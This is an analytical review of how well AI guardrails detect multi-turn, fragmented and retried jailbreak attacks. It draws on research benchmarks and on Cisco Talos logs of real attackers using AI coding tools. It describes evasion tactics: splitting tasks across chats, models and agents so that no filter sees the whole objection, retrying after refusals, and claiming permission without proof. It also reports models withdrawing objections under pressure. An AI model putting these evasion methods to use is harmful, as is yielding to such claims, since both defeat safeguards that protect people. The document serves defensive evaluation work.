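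Sharma and colleagues make a related point about tasks with many steps. Based on their most successful tester's results, they assume that an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. For a ten-step task, the chance of getting ten detailed answers would be 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 percent. A filter could therefore make a complicated project much harder without catching every harmful answer. They call the model illustrative because it treats the steps as independent and equally difficult.

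But this doesn't help much against fragmentation. The 60 percent comes from questions that the filter was meant to block. If an attacker can divide the task into questions that the filter isn't designed to block, the chance of success at each step could be close to 100 percent, so ten steps would be little harder than one.

The attacker can also put the parts together outside the conversation. One part might come from a second chat, another from a different company's model and a third from a textbook. No filter that reads a single conversation receives all of them. To connect the parts, a company would have to compare a user's conversations over time, and it would still miss what the user learned elsewhere. This seems the hardest objection to answer with a better filter.

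### How much an output filter catches after a miss

Even when a harmful answer appears, the filter has to recognise it. In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a filter recognises harmful answers after an input filter has missed the attack. The researchers, at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, built a guardrail with two agents. The input agent compares each prompt with about 2,400 stored jailbreak prompts and with summaries of 30 research papers on attacks. The output agent compares each answer with about 900 stored answers from earlier jailbreaks.

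For this test, the researchers used only attacks that had drawn a harmful answer from the target model, according to an automated judge. A perfect output filter would therefore have caught every attack that passed the input filter. Out of every 1,000 such attacks, the three guardrails that check both sides would produce these results:

| Guardrail | Missed at input | Then caught at output | Missed by both |
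|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 562 | 17 | 545 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 408 | 56 | 352 |
| GuardrailAgent | 137 | 22 | 115 |

GuardrailAgent's output check caught 15.9 percent of the attacks that its input check had missed. Llama Guard 4 caught 13.7 percent and OpenAI Moderation 3.1 percent. AutoDefense, which has no input filter and uses several language models to examine every answer, caught 47.3 percent of the attacks.

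These figures are a poor result for output filters, but the test does not cover the case that matters most here, a filter that reads a whole multi-turn conversation. The attacks were single prompts, and GuardrailAgent's output agent reads only the answer. This part of the study targeted ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model from 2023. The researchers chose it, along with two other models of about the same age, because its built-in safety was relatively weak. A newer model would probably refuse more of the attacks, and the harmful answers that remained could be easier or harder to recognise.

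Sharma and colleagues had a much better result with their prototype. On a sample of queries from the bounty programme, about 14 percent of attacks succeeded against Claude's own training alone. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2 percent, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5 percent, so the output classifier stopped about three quarters of the attacks that were still succeeding. The output classifier had the advantage of covering only one subject, and the prototype was strict enough to refuse 44 percent of ordinary traffic.

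An output filter can also help the input filter improve. When GuardrailAgent's output agent catches an attack that the input agent missed, the system stores the prompt to compare with future prompts. The input agent started with no stored examples, and its detection rate rose from 3.3 to 80 percent after about 90 attack prompts. It improved much less against two methods that keep rewording a prompt in response to the model's answers. The system also learns nothing from an attack that gets past both agents.

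### What the user has already read

Most chat products stream their answers, so the user starts reading before the model has finished writing. A filter may then identify a harmful answer correctly but too late. If an answer contains eight instructions and the harm becomes clear only at the fifth, a filter that checks each instruction before releasing it has already released four, and one that checks in the background may have let through five or six.

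Amazon lets developers choose between these arrangements. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the default mode causes some delay because it holds back one or more pieces of the answer until the guardrail has checked them. In the asynchronous mode, the user receives each piece immediately while the check runs. AWS warns that the user may therefore see inappropriate content before the check finishes. If the guardrail finds any, it blocks only the pieces that follow.

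The software company MuleSoft offers a gateway that can use Azure AI Content Safety to check answers, but it passes streamed answers through unchecked. By contrast, the security company F5 says that for requests to several model providers, its software collects the whole answer and checks it before the user sees any of it.

Errors in the software around a classifier can also let text through. During Anthropic's first bounty programme, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a fault that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, roughly a hundred words, after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

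Holding back the complete answer until it has been checked solves the problem for that answer, but makes the user wait. GuardrailAgent's output check alone takes 3.6 seconds on average. A bank's customer might accept that delay, but a voice assistant user probably would not.

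## The view that persistence and the model matter more than gradual dialogue

A simpler explanation for the success of gradual attacks is that a ten-turn conversation gives the attacker ten attempts. Someone who tries ten times will succeed more often than someone who tries once, even if the first nine messages do nothing to prepare for the tenth, as both views so far assume they do. Retrying could therefore explain much of the apparent power of gradual attacks, and the outcome would depend mainly on how reliably the model refuses. A company that accepts this view would worry less about whether its filter checks the whole conversation, and more about which model it uses and how many times a user can try.

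### What extra attempts are worth

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. At 5 percent per attempt, ten attempts give 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give an example in which a 1 percent chance per attempt grows to about 60 percent over 90 attempts.

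They also tested whether plain repetition works. In their baseline test, Llama 2, a small open model from 2023, gave no harmful answers to 50 forbidden requests. The researchers then sent each request 100 times without rewording it or using a jailbreak technique. For half of the requests, an automated judge found at least one answer specific and convincing enough to count as harmful. The model chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request at first and answer it on a later try. The 50 percent may be too high, though, because the judge had 100 chances per request to make a mistake, and some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

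The formula usually overstates what persistence adds, because some requests are much harder to get answered than others. If half of the requests have a 10 percent chance per attempt and the other half have none, the average is still 5 percent, but ten attempts succeed on only 33 percent of requests. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran scripted multi-turn attacks from several collections up to ten times each. Attacks from one collection, RedQueen, succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini 6.2 percent of the time on the first try and 21.8 percent within ten tries. Independent attempts with equal odds would have given 47 percent.

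*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by giving each request its own probability of success, drawn from a Beta distribution. In this model, the share of requests still unbroken after *N* attempts eventually falls in proportion to *N*^−*α*, where a small *α* means that many requests are almost unbreakable. More attempts still break more requests, but more slowly than the simple formula predicts. Suppose half of the requests have succeeded after 100 attempts. With *α* = 0.4, about 80 percent will have succeeded after 1,000 attempts, whereas the simple formula predicts 99.9 percent. Using 100 attempts per request, the researchers predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline method.

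### Do long attacks succeed by retrying?

Comparisons between long and short attacks often give the long attack more attempts. *AutoAdv* (2025) describes an automated attacker that revises its messages in response to the model, and reports 86 percent success over five turns, compared with 35 percent in one. But if five independent attempts each had a 35 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed 88 percent of the time, so retrying alone could account for the whole difference.

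*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison. It ran five multi-turn attacks with each attack's original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the model, then again with at most ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts.

| Attack | GPT-4o, up to 50 exchanges | GPT-4o, up to 10 | GPT-5, up to 50 exchanges | GPT-5, up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 24.1% | 24.8% |
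| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 81.1% | 45.9% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 35.2% | 15.1% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 71.1% | 65.4% |
| XTeaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 56.6% | 31.8% |

Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker and XTeaming lost between 20 and 35 points against GPT-5. The retry explanation fits these three well, because they depend on backtracking or on starting again with a new approach, and the smaller budget took away much of their ability to do so.

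This view fits Crescendo and Foot-in-the-Door much less well. They are the closest of the five to a pure gradual attack because both escalate in small steps, and both lost little or nothing under the smaller budget. However, that budget still allowed some retries, and Foot-in-the-Door's high scores came largely from a lenient judge.

In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used trial and error to train small attacker models to write either one message or two. Against the open model Qwen3-32B, the one-message attacker succeeded 89 percent of the time and the two-message attacker 28 percent. The one-message attacker also did much better against three of the other four models, and the two were about level on the last. Part of the reason may be that a two-message attacker is harder to train, since it's less clear which message caused a success.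 But an attacker who can practise on the target thousands of times evidently doesn't need a long conversation.

*M2S* (2025) reports that multi-turn attacks condensed into a single message work about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. It also found that specialised guardrail models were vulnerable to the condensed versions, and lack of memory cannot explain those misses.

If retrying explains most of the danger, a company can reduce the danger without analysing the conversation. In the 5 percent example, ending the conversation after the third refusal would cut the attacker's chance from 40 percent to 14 percent. The limit would have to apply to the user's account, or the attacker could open a new conversation. The limit would do little against an attack whose early messages get helpful answers, since there would be no refusals to count.

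### What retrying does not explain

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested how much of a successful attack is necessary. They removed messages from the beginning, sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation, and looked for the shortest remaining sequence that got as far as the original. Across 111 successful five-turn attacks, that sequence averaged 51 percent of the messages, or two to three out of five. If the final message alone had always been enough, the average would have been 20 percent.

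So these attacks contain a lot of padding, but most still need some preparation. The padding may also have helped the attacker earlier, because the model's replies to it could have guided the search for messages that worked.

The same researchers gave failed attacks five more turns, which raised one attack's success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna from 13.8 to 22.0 percent. When they went back to the most promising point and kept only the messages needed to reach it, the rate rose to 33.9 percent. The shorter history worked better here, although *AutoAdv* suggests that a long exchange wears down a model's defences. The comparison is probably not quite fair, because finding the shorter history takes extra runs against the model.

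Better evidence that preparation matters comes from how models respond to the same request at different points in a conversation. According to *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), a request that the model refuses early on may succeed after enough context. Repeating the request from the start would not produce that effect. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) offers a possible explanation, based on the numbers a model produces internally as it processes text. By the end of a Crescendo conversation, the numbers for the model's harmful answer were closer to those for harmless text than to those for harmful text. The attack also got past a defence called circuit breakers, apparently because these conversations produce such different internal numbers from single-message attacks.

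Song and colleagues allowed one attempt per attack and found that the advantage of multi-turn attacks over single messages grew with the number of turns. This is weaker evidence against the retry explanation than it appears, because the comparison favours the multi-turn attacks. The researchers collected those attacks from conversations that had already succeeded against several test models, which in effect gave them extra attempts before the test began. A different program wrote the single messages, apparently without the same selection.

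Preparation and retrying therefore both seem to contribute, and how much each contributes depends on the attack. None of these tests put a commercial filter in front of the model, so they do not show which of the two makes a guardrail miss more attacks.

### Cisco's comparison of 15 models

The other part of this view is that an attack's success depends more on the model's own refusals than on the filter. Conley and Chang's *Proprietary Problems*, which Cisco published in May 2026, shows how much resistance to attack varies between models. The study tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, 30,090 in total. The researchers also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies.

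The table gives the attack success rates. For four of the Claude models, it shows the single-turn range for all five as a group.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
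| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2–3.6% | 16.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.2–3.6% | 13.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2–3.6% | 13.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.2–3.6% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Within 15 points of multi-turn | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Within 15 points of multi-turn | 12.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Attack success depended far more on the model than on the technique. Multi-turn success rates ranged from 7.9 to 88.3 percent across models. Across five families of attack, with results from all models pooled, the success rate ranged only from 20 percent for Crescendo-style escalation to 30 percent for role-play. A company using Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning would need a filter that stopped 91 percent of otherwise successful attacks to match Nova 2 Lite with no filter. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode cut the success rate by about half.

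Some of the difference between models may still come from filters. Conley and Chang describe their results as the behaviour of base models, without the content filters a customer might add. But Zhang and colleagues warn that tests of closed models can also reflect the provider's hidden safeguards, such as the safety classifiers around GPT-5. A customer who switches models may therefore also change filters.

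Conley and Chang gave each single prompt one chance to succeed, but let multi-turn attackers try again after a refusal. For GPT-5.4, about ten independent attempts, each with the single-turn success rate, would produce the multi-turn rate. For GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok without reasoning, about five would be enough. Retrying could therefore explain the higher multi-turn rates for these models, but the researchers did not test this by sending the single prompts repeatedly.

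Nova 2 Lite's results are difficult to explain under either view. Attackers succeeded 34.1 percent of the time with single prompts but only 7.9 percent of the time over several turns, and the other two Nova models also resisted attacks much better in the multi-turn test. Extra attempts cannot make the same attack less likely to succeed. Perhaps the Nova models refuse more often once a conversation has revealed what the user wants. More likely, the two tests used different attacks, and the single prompts happened to include techniques that work well on Nova. If so, the increases for the other models also partly reflect the difference in attacks. It is safer to compare models within one column than to compare the columns.

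The study tested models, not separate guardrail products. Its results support the claim that no tested model is safe by itself, but they don't show whether a guardrail would have caught the attacks. Cisco, which has a commercial interest in the question, nevertheless concludes that protection has to move outside the model, and names its own product, AI Defense, as an example.

The exact rates are also becoming outdated. The study itself tested both older and newer versions of some models, such as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and by October 2026 Wei and colleagues were testing the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Newer versions are not always more resistant, as Claude Opus 4.6 had a higher multi-turn rate than Opus 4.5.

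### What real attackers did

Laboratory attacks may differ from those people use in practice. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, published an analysis of prompt logs from people who used AI coding tools for crime, hacking and security research. The group drew on material that hackers had accidentally exposed online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

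Talos found that most of the time, the user claimed to have permission, for instance by saying that they owned the system, and the model complied. It found no sophisticated encoding or trickery. This supports the view that gradual dialogue matters less than the research literature suggests, because a claim of permission fits in one message and needs no preparation. Letting a filter see more of the conversation would often help little, because nothing in the conversation may show whether the claim is true.

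The outcome then depends on how readily the model accepts the user's claims, which varied across the logged conversations. In some, it asked for proof of authorisation before continuing, while in others a short claim of ownership was enough.

Persistence helped too. One user wanted to send bulk email to a large list of addresses, and the model at first called the plan close to phishing. The user argued, then made one more unverified claim about where the addresses came from, and the model withdrew its objection. Another user met strong resistance only after the model had delivered the basic attack tool. A third gave up on a model that kept refusing and moved to an uncensored one. Someone attacking a bank's assistant can't switch models this way, because the bank chooses the model.

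These cases cannot provide a success rate, because Talos does not report how often models refused, and people who expose their logs by accident may be less skilled than those who don't. Talos also uses "guardrails" loosely, so it is often unclear whether a provider's filter or the model's training failed. Both have difficulty recognizing malicious requests in coding tools, since many people who ask for help with security testing have a legitimate reason.

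Talos also found attackers dividing tasks across sessions and files. The most extreme example was an automated hacking toolkit called Hephaestus, which gave narrow jobs to more than a dozen AI agents, none of which had the full objective. Talos found little or no sign that the models resisted.

This tactic does not fit the retry explanation, because each part contributes to the result. Like a fragmentation attack spread over separate chats, it also defeats a filter that rereads an entire conversation, because each conversation contains only part of the task and that part may look harmless.

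## How coverage of gradual attacks is measured

The logs that Cisco Talos analysed show how some attackers behave, but not what share of attacks a filter would catch. A controlled test can measure that share, but the result depends on how the tester counts. Suppose a filter is tested on 100 attacks of five turns each. It flags one message in each of 60 attacks, but in 20 of those the flag comes after the user has received the harmful answer. Its recall is 12 percent if the tester counts messages (60 of 500), 60 percent if the tester counts conversations, and 40 percent if the tester counts only conversations flagged before the harmful answer.

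### Messages, conversations and deadlines

Scoring a filter on each message works for single-message attacks but is unfair for gradual ones, because the early messages may be harmless in themselves and passing them is arguably not a mistake. If the tester scores each conversation instead, the filter needs only one correct flag per attack, but the tester has to decide how late that flag can come.

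*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) sets a deadline for catching each attack. *τ*\* is the last turn that the user can safely see, and *τ* is the last turn that the filter lets the user see. The filter has caught the attack only if *τ* ≤ *τ*\*. For example, if the sixth answer is the first harmful one, the filter can read it before deciding but has to keep the user from seeing it, so a first flag at turn seven is a miss.

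The same researchers also test an earlier deadline, which requires the filter to stop the first malicious request before the model answers it. They set the open filter Qwen3Guard to stop 5 percent of harmless conversations. At that setting, it missed 21.2 percent of one set of attacks under the answer deadline and 45.2 percent under the earlier request deadline. The deadline may not explain the whole difference, because the filter judged answers in one test and requests in the other.

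Some designs cannot meet either deadline for the answer they are checking. In the defence that *THRD* (2026) describes, one component evaluates each answer only after the user has received it, and the verdict affects the next turn. *THRD* argues that a single partly helpful answer is rarely a complete violation. That is plausible for an attack that needs several answers, but not for one that gets everything in a single answer. According to *Cognitive Firewall*, another defence, TurnGate, aims to block at the earliest turn that enables harm, which may come well before any answer that looks harmful.

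*Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (2026) argues that some attacks become detectable only across several sessions, and that a test should match the level at which the attacker's intent becomes visible. For those attacks, the tester would have to count users or accounts rather than conversations.

The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per message or per conversation. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless messages, each independently of the others. The chance that it passes every message in a harmless 20-message conversation is 0.99^20, or about 82 percent, so it interrupts about 18 percent of such conversations. A vendor counting messages could therefore accurately report 1 percent while a customer counting conversations measures 18 percent. To interrupt only 1 percent of these conversations, the filter would need a false-alarm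 rate of about 0.05 percent per message. Real false alarms probably cluster in conversations on sensitive subjects, which would lower the 18 percent figure, though not below 1 percent.

Conversation length therefore matters when a test compares attacks with harmless conversations. In the test set that Albrethsen and colleagues used for DeepContext, the median attack had seven turns and the median harmless conversation had four. A filter that flags 1 percent of harmless messages would interrupt 3.9 percent of four-turn conversations and 6.8 percent of seven-turn ones. Because the harmless conversations in the test set are shorter, a filter has fewer chances to flag one by mistake than to catch an attack.

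Researchers have not agreed on how to report false alarms. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) compared six published defences for AI systems that use tools, and only three had a usable published false-alarm rate. One rate depended on the threshold, another on the underlying model and the third on which protections were switched on.

### How early a filter detects an attack

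Mean turns to detection is the average turn at which a filter first flags an attack. It excludes attacks the filter never flags, so a lower mean does not always indicate a better filter. Suppose one filter catches 30 obvious attacks at turn two and misses the rest, for a mean of 2. A better filter catches the same 30 at turn two and another 50 at turn six. Its mean is 4.5, so it looks slower even though it is no later than the first filter on any attack.

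Albrethsen and colleagues found this pattern in their own results. Qwen3Guard had the lowest mean detection turn, 3.12, but its recall was only 36 percent, compared with a mean of 4.24 and 83 percent recall for DeepContext. They concluded that Qwen3Guard was mainly catching obvious attacks. A crude correction is to count every missed attack as detected at turn eight, just after the median attack ends. This raises Qwen3Guard's mean to about 6.2 and DeepContext's to about 4.9, which reverses their order.

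The average also gives no indication of whether the flag came in time. *CivicShield* (2026), which proposes a defence for government chatbots, reports both the detection turn and the length of the attack:

| Simulated attack | Average length in turns | Average detection turn | Share of the attack completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 6.4 | 4.2 | 66% |
| Crescendo | 11.6 | 4.8 | 41% |
| Slow drift | 20.6 | 11.7 | 57% |

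The defence detected hybrid attacks earliest by turn number, but latest as a share of the attack's length. The number of turns between detection and the harmful request is more useful than either figure. In the Crescendo attacks, that request came at turns 9 to 12, and the defence detected the attack at least four turns earlier on average. It may still have detected some attacks too late.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study patients over time, handles conversations of different lengths better than a simple count does. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies it to models rather than filters, to estimate the share of conversations that remain safe through turn eight. Suppose 10 of 100 conversations produce a harmful answer at turn one, 40 end safely there, and 10 of the remaining 50 produce a harmful answer at turn two. A simple count gives 80 percent safe. The survival estimate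 is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent, because the turn-two failures are divided by only the 50 conversations that reached turn two. A tester could use the same calculation to estimate the share of attacks that a filter has not yet flagged.

*SaFeR-Steer* also separates failure at the final turn from failure at any turn. A model that gives a harmful answer at turn three and refuses at turn eight passes a final-turn test, although the user already has the answer.

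### Testing the filter alone or the whole system

Wang and colleagues measure the filter and the whole system with two different rates. For an input filter, they amount to:

- pass rate = attacks that the filter allows ÷ all attacks
- attack success rate = attacks that the filter allows and the model answers harmfully ÷ all attacks

The pass rate is 1 minus recall. The attack success rate is the pass rate multiplied by the share of passed attacks that get a harmful answer, and that share depends on the model. A system can therefore have a low attack success rate even if its filter is weak. Suppose one filter passes 90 percent of attacks to a model that answers 2 percent of them harmfully, so 1.8 percent succeed. Another filter passes only 10 percent, but to a model that answers half of them harmfully, so 5 percent succeed. The first system is safer despite its worse filter, but it could lose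 that advantage if the company switches to a cheaper model that gives harmful answers more often.

Wang and colleagues tested an early version of Prompt Guard in front of the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the filter let through every attack in two collections. The attack success rate was 4.4 percent for MultiJail, a set of single prompts in Bengali, and 91 percent for X-Teaming, an adaptive multi-turn attack. Both rates were the same without the filter. Someone who read only the MultiJail result might wrongly conclude that the filter had stopped over 95 percent of the attacks.

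Even the pass rate can make an output filter look more effective than it is. An early version of Llama Guard passed 96.7 percent of the ActorAttack queries when it checked inputs and 22.3 percent when it checked outputs. But the attack success rate was almost the same in both cases, at 22.0 percent with the input check and 22.3 percent with the output check, compared with 22.7 percent with no filter. The output check prevented only about two of the 136 harmful answers that the model gave to 600 queries. For all three output filters in the study, the pass rate equals the attack success rate, apparently because the model's own refusals count as answers that the filter did not pass.

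A tester can avoid this by measuring an output filter only on harmful answers, or by reporting the attack success rate with and without the filter. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem instead instruct the model to comply more readily, so that it refuses fewer attacks before the filter can act. Llama Guard 3, run without the conversation history, missed 22.6 percent of attacks written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the ordinary model and 47.6 percent with the compliant one. The second figure is a better measure of the filter, but the first is closer to what a customer would experience.

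### False alarms when attacks are rare

In most products nearly all conversations are harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alerts than real ones. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, a million conversations include 1,000 attacks. A filter with 80 percent recall catches 800 of them. If its false-alarm rate is 3 percent per conversation, it also flags 29,970 of the 999,000 harmless conversations. Only 800 of its 30,770 alerts, about 2.6 percent, are correct.

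If *π* is the share of conversations that are attacks, precision is recall × *π* divided by (recall × *π* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *π*)). The general formula appears in *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026), a paper about attacks on industrial networks.

*Peak + Accumulation* (2026) tested a way of scoring whole conversations on 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations. It reports 90.8 percent recall, a 1.2 percent false-alarm rate and 81.5 percent precision. Attacks made up 5.5 percent of the test. At a more realistic rate of one attack per 1,000 conversations, the formula gives a precision of about 7 percent, assuming the same recall and false-alarm rate. The paper's accuracy of 98.4 percent is also less impressive than it looks, because a filter that never flagged anything would have scored 94.5 percent.

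Precision also depends on which harmless cases the tester includes. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) set one detector's threshold to aim for 80 percent recall. The detector flagged 11.8 percent of ordinary harmless cases but 38.7 percent of "hard negatives", which are harmless cases that resemble attacks. If attacks made up 0.1 percent of cases, its precision would be 0.4 percent, so about one alert in 250 would be for a real attack. The detector also flagged 21.8 percent of failed attacks, which the study counted as false alarms, though a security team would probably want those alerts.

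Mishra and colleagues had to replace their harmless examples for a similar reason. The "negative" part of CoSafe, an existing test set, contained many direct single-message attacks, so flags on it were not necessarily false alarms. They used about 1,000 ordinary chatbot conversations instead. One of their detectors flagged 11.6 percent of these with a threshold set on the first version of their benchmark, and 20 percent with a threshold set on a paraphrased version, although both were set to reach 90 percent recall. The researchers had also removed conversations with known unsafe keywords, which are the most likely to cause false alarms, so the rates in ordinary use could be higher.

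### What a small test can rule out

Testing conversations takes longer than testing single messages, so some tests are small. A filter with a true recall of *r* misses eight out of eight attacks with probability (1 − *r*)^8. At 30 percent recall, that is 0.7^8, or about 6 percent, which is unlikely but possible. By the usual 5 percent standard, zero catches in eight attacks rules out only a recall above about 31 percent. Ruling out a recall of 5 percent or more would take 59 misses in a row.

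Perfect scores are also uncertain when the sample is small. Only nine of the 588 attacks in *Peak + Accumulation* are from the set it labels multi-turn. The method caught all nine, which is still compatible with a true recall of about 72 percent. Larger tests also yield small samples when their results are split into groups. Albrethsen and colleagues took 35 attacks from each of six sources. If a filter catches 60 percent of attacks, the margin of error is about 7 points either way for all 210 attacks, but about 16 points for the 35 from a single source.

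These calculations assume that the attacks are independent. Eight rewordings of one attack provide much less information than eight different attacks, because a filter that misses one wording will probably miss the others.

### Recorded attacks and adaptive tests

A recorded test sends every filter the same messages, which makes the comparison fair and lets other researchers repeat it. In an adaptive test, the attacker can change approach after each reply, as a real attacker would. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), a study of automated judges, lists two limits that apply to many other tests as well. Its tests used fixed conversation histories, so the attacker could not respond to new answers, and they did not assume that the attacker knew how the defence worked.

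Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than static ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 defences and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) also found a large gap between adaptive and static attacks against recent models.

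Adaptive results are harder to compare with others, though, because they depend on the attacker's budget, as Zhang, Wei and colleagues found in *MT-JailBench*. The attacker also writes different messages each time. In Wang and colleagues' study, X-Teaming's success rate rose from 91 to 96 percent when they added Llama Guard's output check. The check can't have made the model more harmful, so the increase is presumably due to chance, which is quite possible with only 100 attack goals.

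Replaying a conversation recorded against another model can make the whole system look safer than it is, because the recorded attacker can't adapt to the new model's answers. The MHJ collection of human-written attacks contains only the users' messages, so Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem had Gemini 2.5 Flash write new answers. But the person who wrote the fourth message was responding to the original model's third answer. If the new model refuses at turn three, the fourth message still continues as if the model had helped. A real attacker would try something else, so the replayed attack is more likely to fail.

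A refusal in the history might alert a conversation-level filter to an attack that it would otherwise have missed. But if the model never produces the earlier answers that the attack was building on, the filter has less evidence of the attack. If the recording includes the original answers, the tester could keep them. The filter would then receive a coherent conversation, but perhaps not one that the company's own model would ever produce.

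When a test replays recorded conversations, the attacker cannot react to the filter. The tester counts the first flag as a catch, but in a live product the attacker might reword the blocked message and continue. A recorded test therefore overstates protection unless the product ends the conversation or restricts the account after a flag.

Attackers will also use methods that no recording contains. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem use known attacks to set a filter's threshold so that it should stop a chosen share of future attacks by the deadline. Their mathematical guarantee holds only if future attacks come from the same mix as the known ones. When the researchers set the threshold with some attack strategies and tested it on others, the filter still stopped the target share in most but not all cases.

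### Human and automated attackers

An automated attacker can produce thousands of conversations cheaply. Skilled people cost more and vary in ability, but they may find attacks that a program misses. In Nasr and colleagues' study, human attackers succeeded in every scenario they tried. *Cognitive Firewall* cites a study in which people succeeded more than 70 percent of the time over several turns, against defences that stopped over 90 percent of single-turn attacks. That comparison changes both the attacker and the number of turns, so it does not show how much of the difference comes from human skill.

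Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem provide a closer comparison, in which every attack has several turns. The table shows the share of attacks that each filter missed when the model had instructions to comply. The researchers set the first four filters to stop 5 percent of harmless conversations. They could not adjust GPT-4.1 because it gives only a yes-or-no verdict, so the brackets show the share of harmless conversations it stopped.

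| Filter | Written by people | Written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Written by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, no history | 68.5% | 47.6% | 28.4% |
| WildGuard | 62.9% | 13.0% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3Guard | 56.2% | 21.2% | 9.6% |
| Conf-Guard | 47.2% | 12.5% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4.1 as a filter | 28.1% (13.5%) | 72.6% (0%) | 59.1% (0%) |

The first four rows suggest that human attacks are much harder to detect, but GPT-4.1 had the opposite result. One likely reason is that the human attacks were paired with different harmless conversations, taken from real chatbot use. GPT-4.1 stopped 13.5 percent of these harmless conversations and none of those in the other two sets. If a filter scores real conversations as more suspicious, the tester has to make it more lenient to keep false alarms at 5 percent, so it misses more attacks. Part of the apparent difficulty of human attacks may therefore come from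 the harmless conversations. Either way, a vendor that tests only on machine-written conversations could overestimate its filter.

### Who decides that an answer is harmful

The deadline for flagging an attack depends on which turn is labeled harmful. If the label is one turn late, the test counts a late flag as a catch, and if it is one turn early, the test counts a timely flag as a miss. In the machine-written conversations of Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, the attacking model labels its own messages as harmless or malicious, and the responding model labels its own answers. The researchers also checked conversations by hand. In a fragmentation attack, there may be no single harmful turn to label.

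Most tests use another language model as the judge, and how well that works is disputed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for answers that models gave under five kinds of attack. On a balanced sample of those answers, four automated judges did only slightly better than chance on average. On plain harmful requests, one judge was 45 percent accurate for one model's answers and 58 percent accurate for another's. Combining judges did not solve the problem, because sometimes nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

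These results exaggerate how inaccurate judges are in ordinary use. People labeled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample left out the many plain refusals that any judge would get right. Llama Guard 3, one of the four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, did much better in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), where it agreed with the human consensus on 94.8 percent of 97 answers. All five of its errors were safe answers that it flagged as harmful.

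Such errors inflate the attack success rate, especially for Best-of-N attacks, which send many variations of a request and count as successful if the judge labels any answer harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for this by multiplying the attack success rate by the judge's precision. If the measured rate is 60 percent but only half of the judge's positive verdicts are right, the corrected rate is 30 percent. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

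Song and colleagues checked judges on multi-turn attacks. Llama Guard called many harmless answers unsafe, while GPT-4.1-mini made fewer such mistakes but agreed with people less often overall. For two of the five models they attacked, two newer judges gave attack success rates that differed by about 30 percent, which would look like a major finding if it were a difference between two filters.

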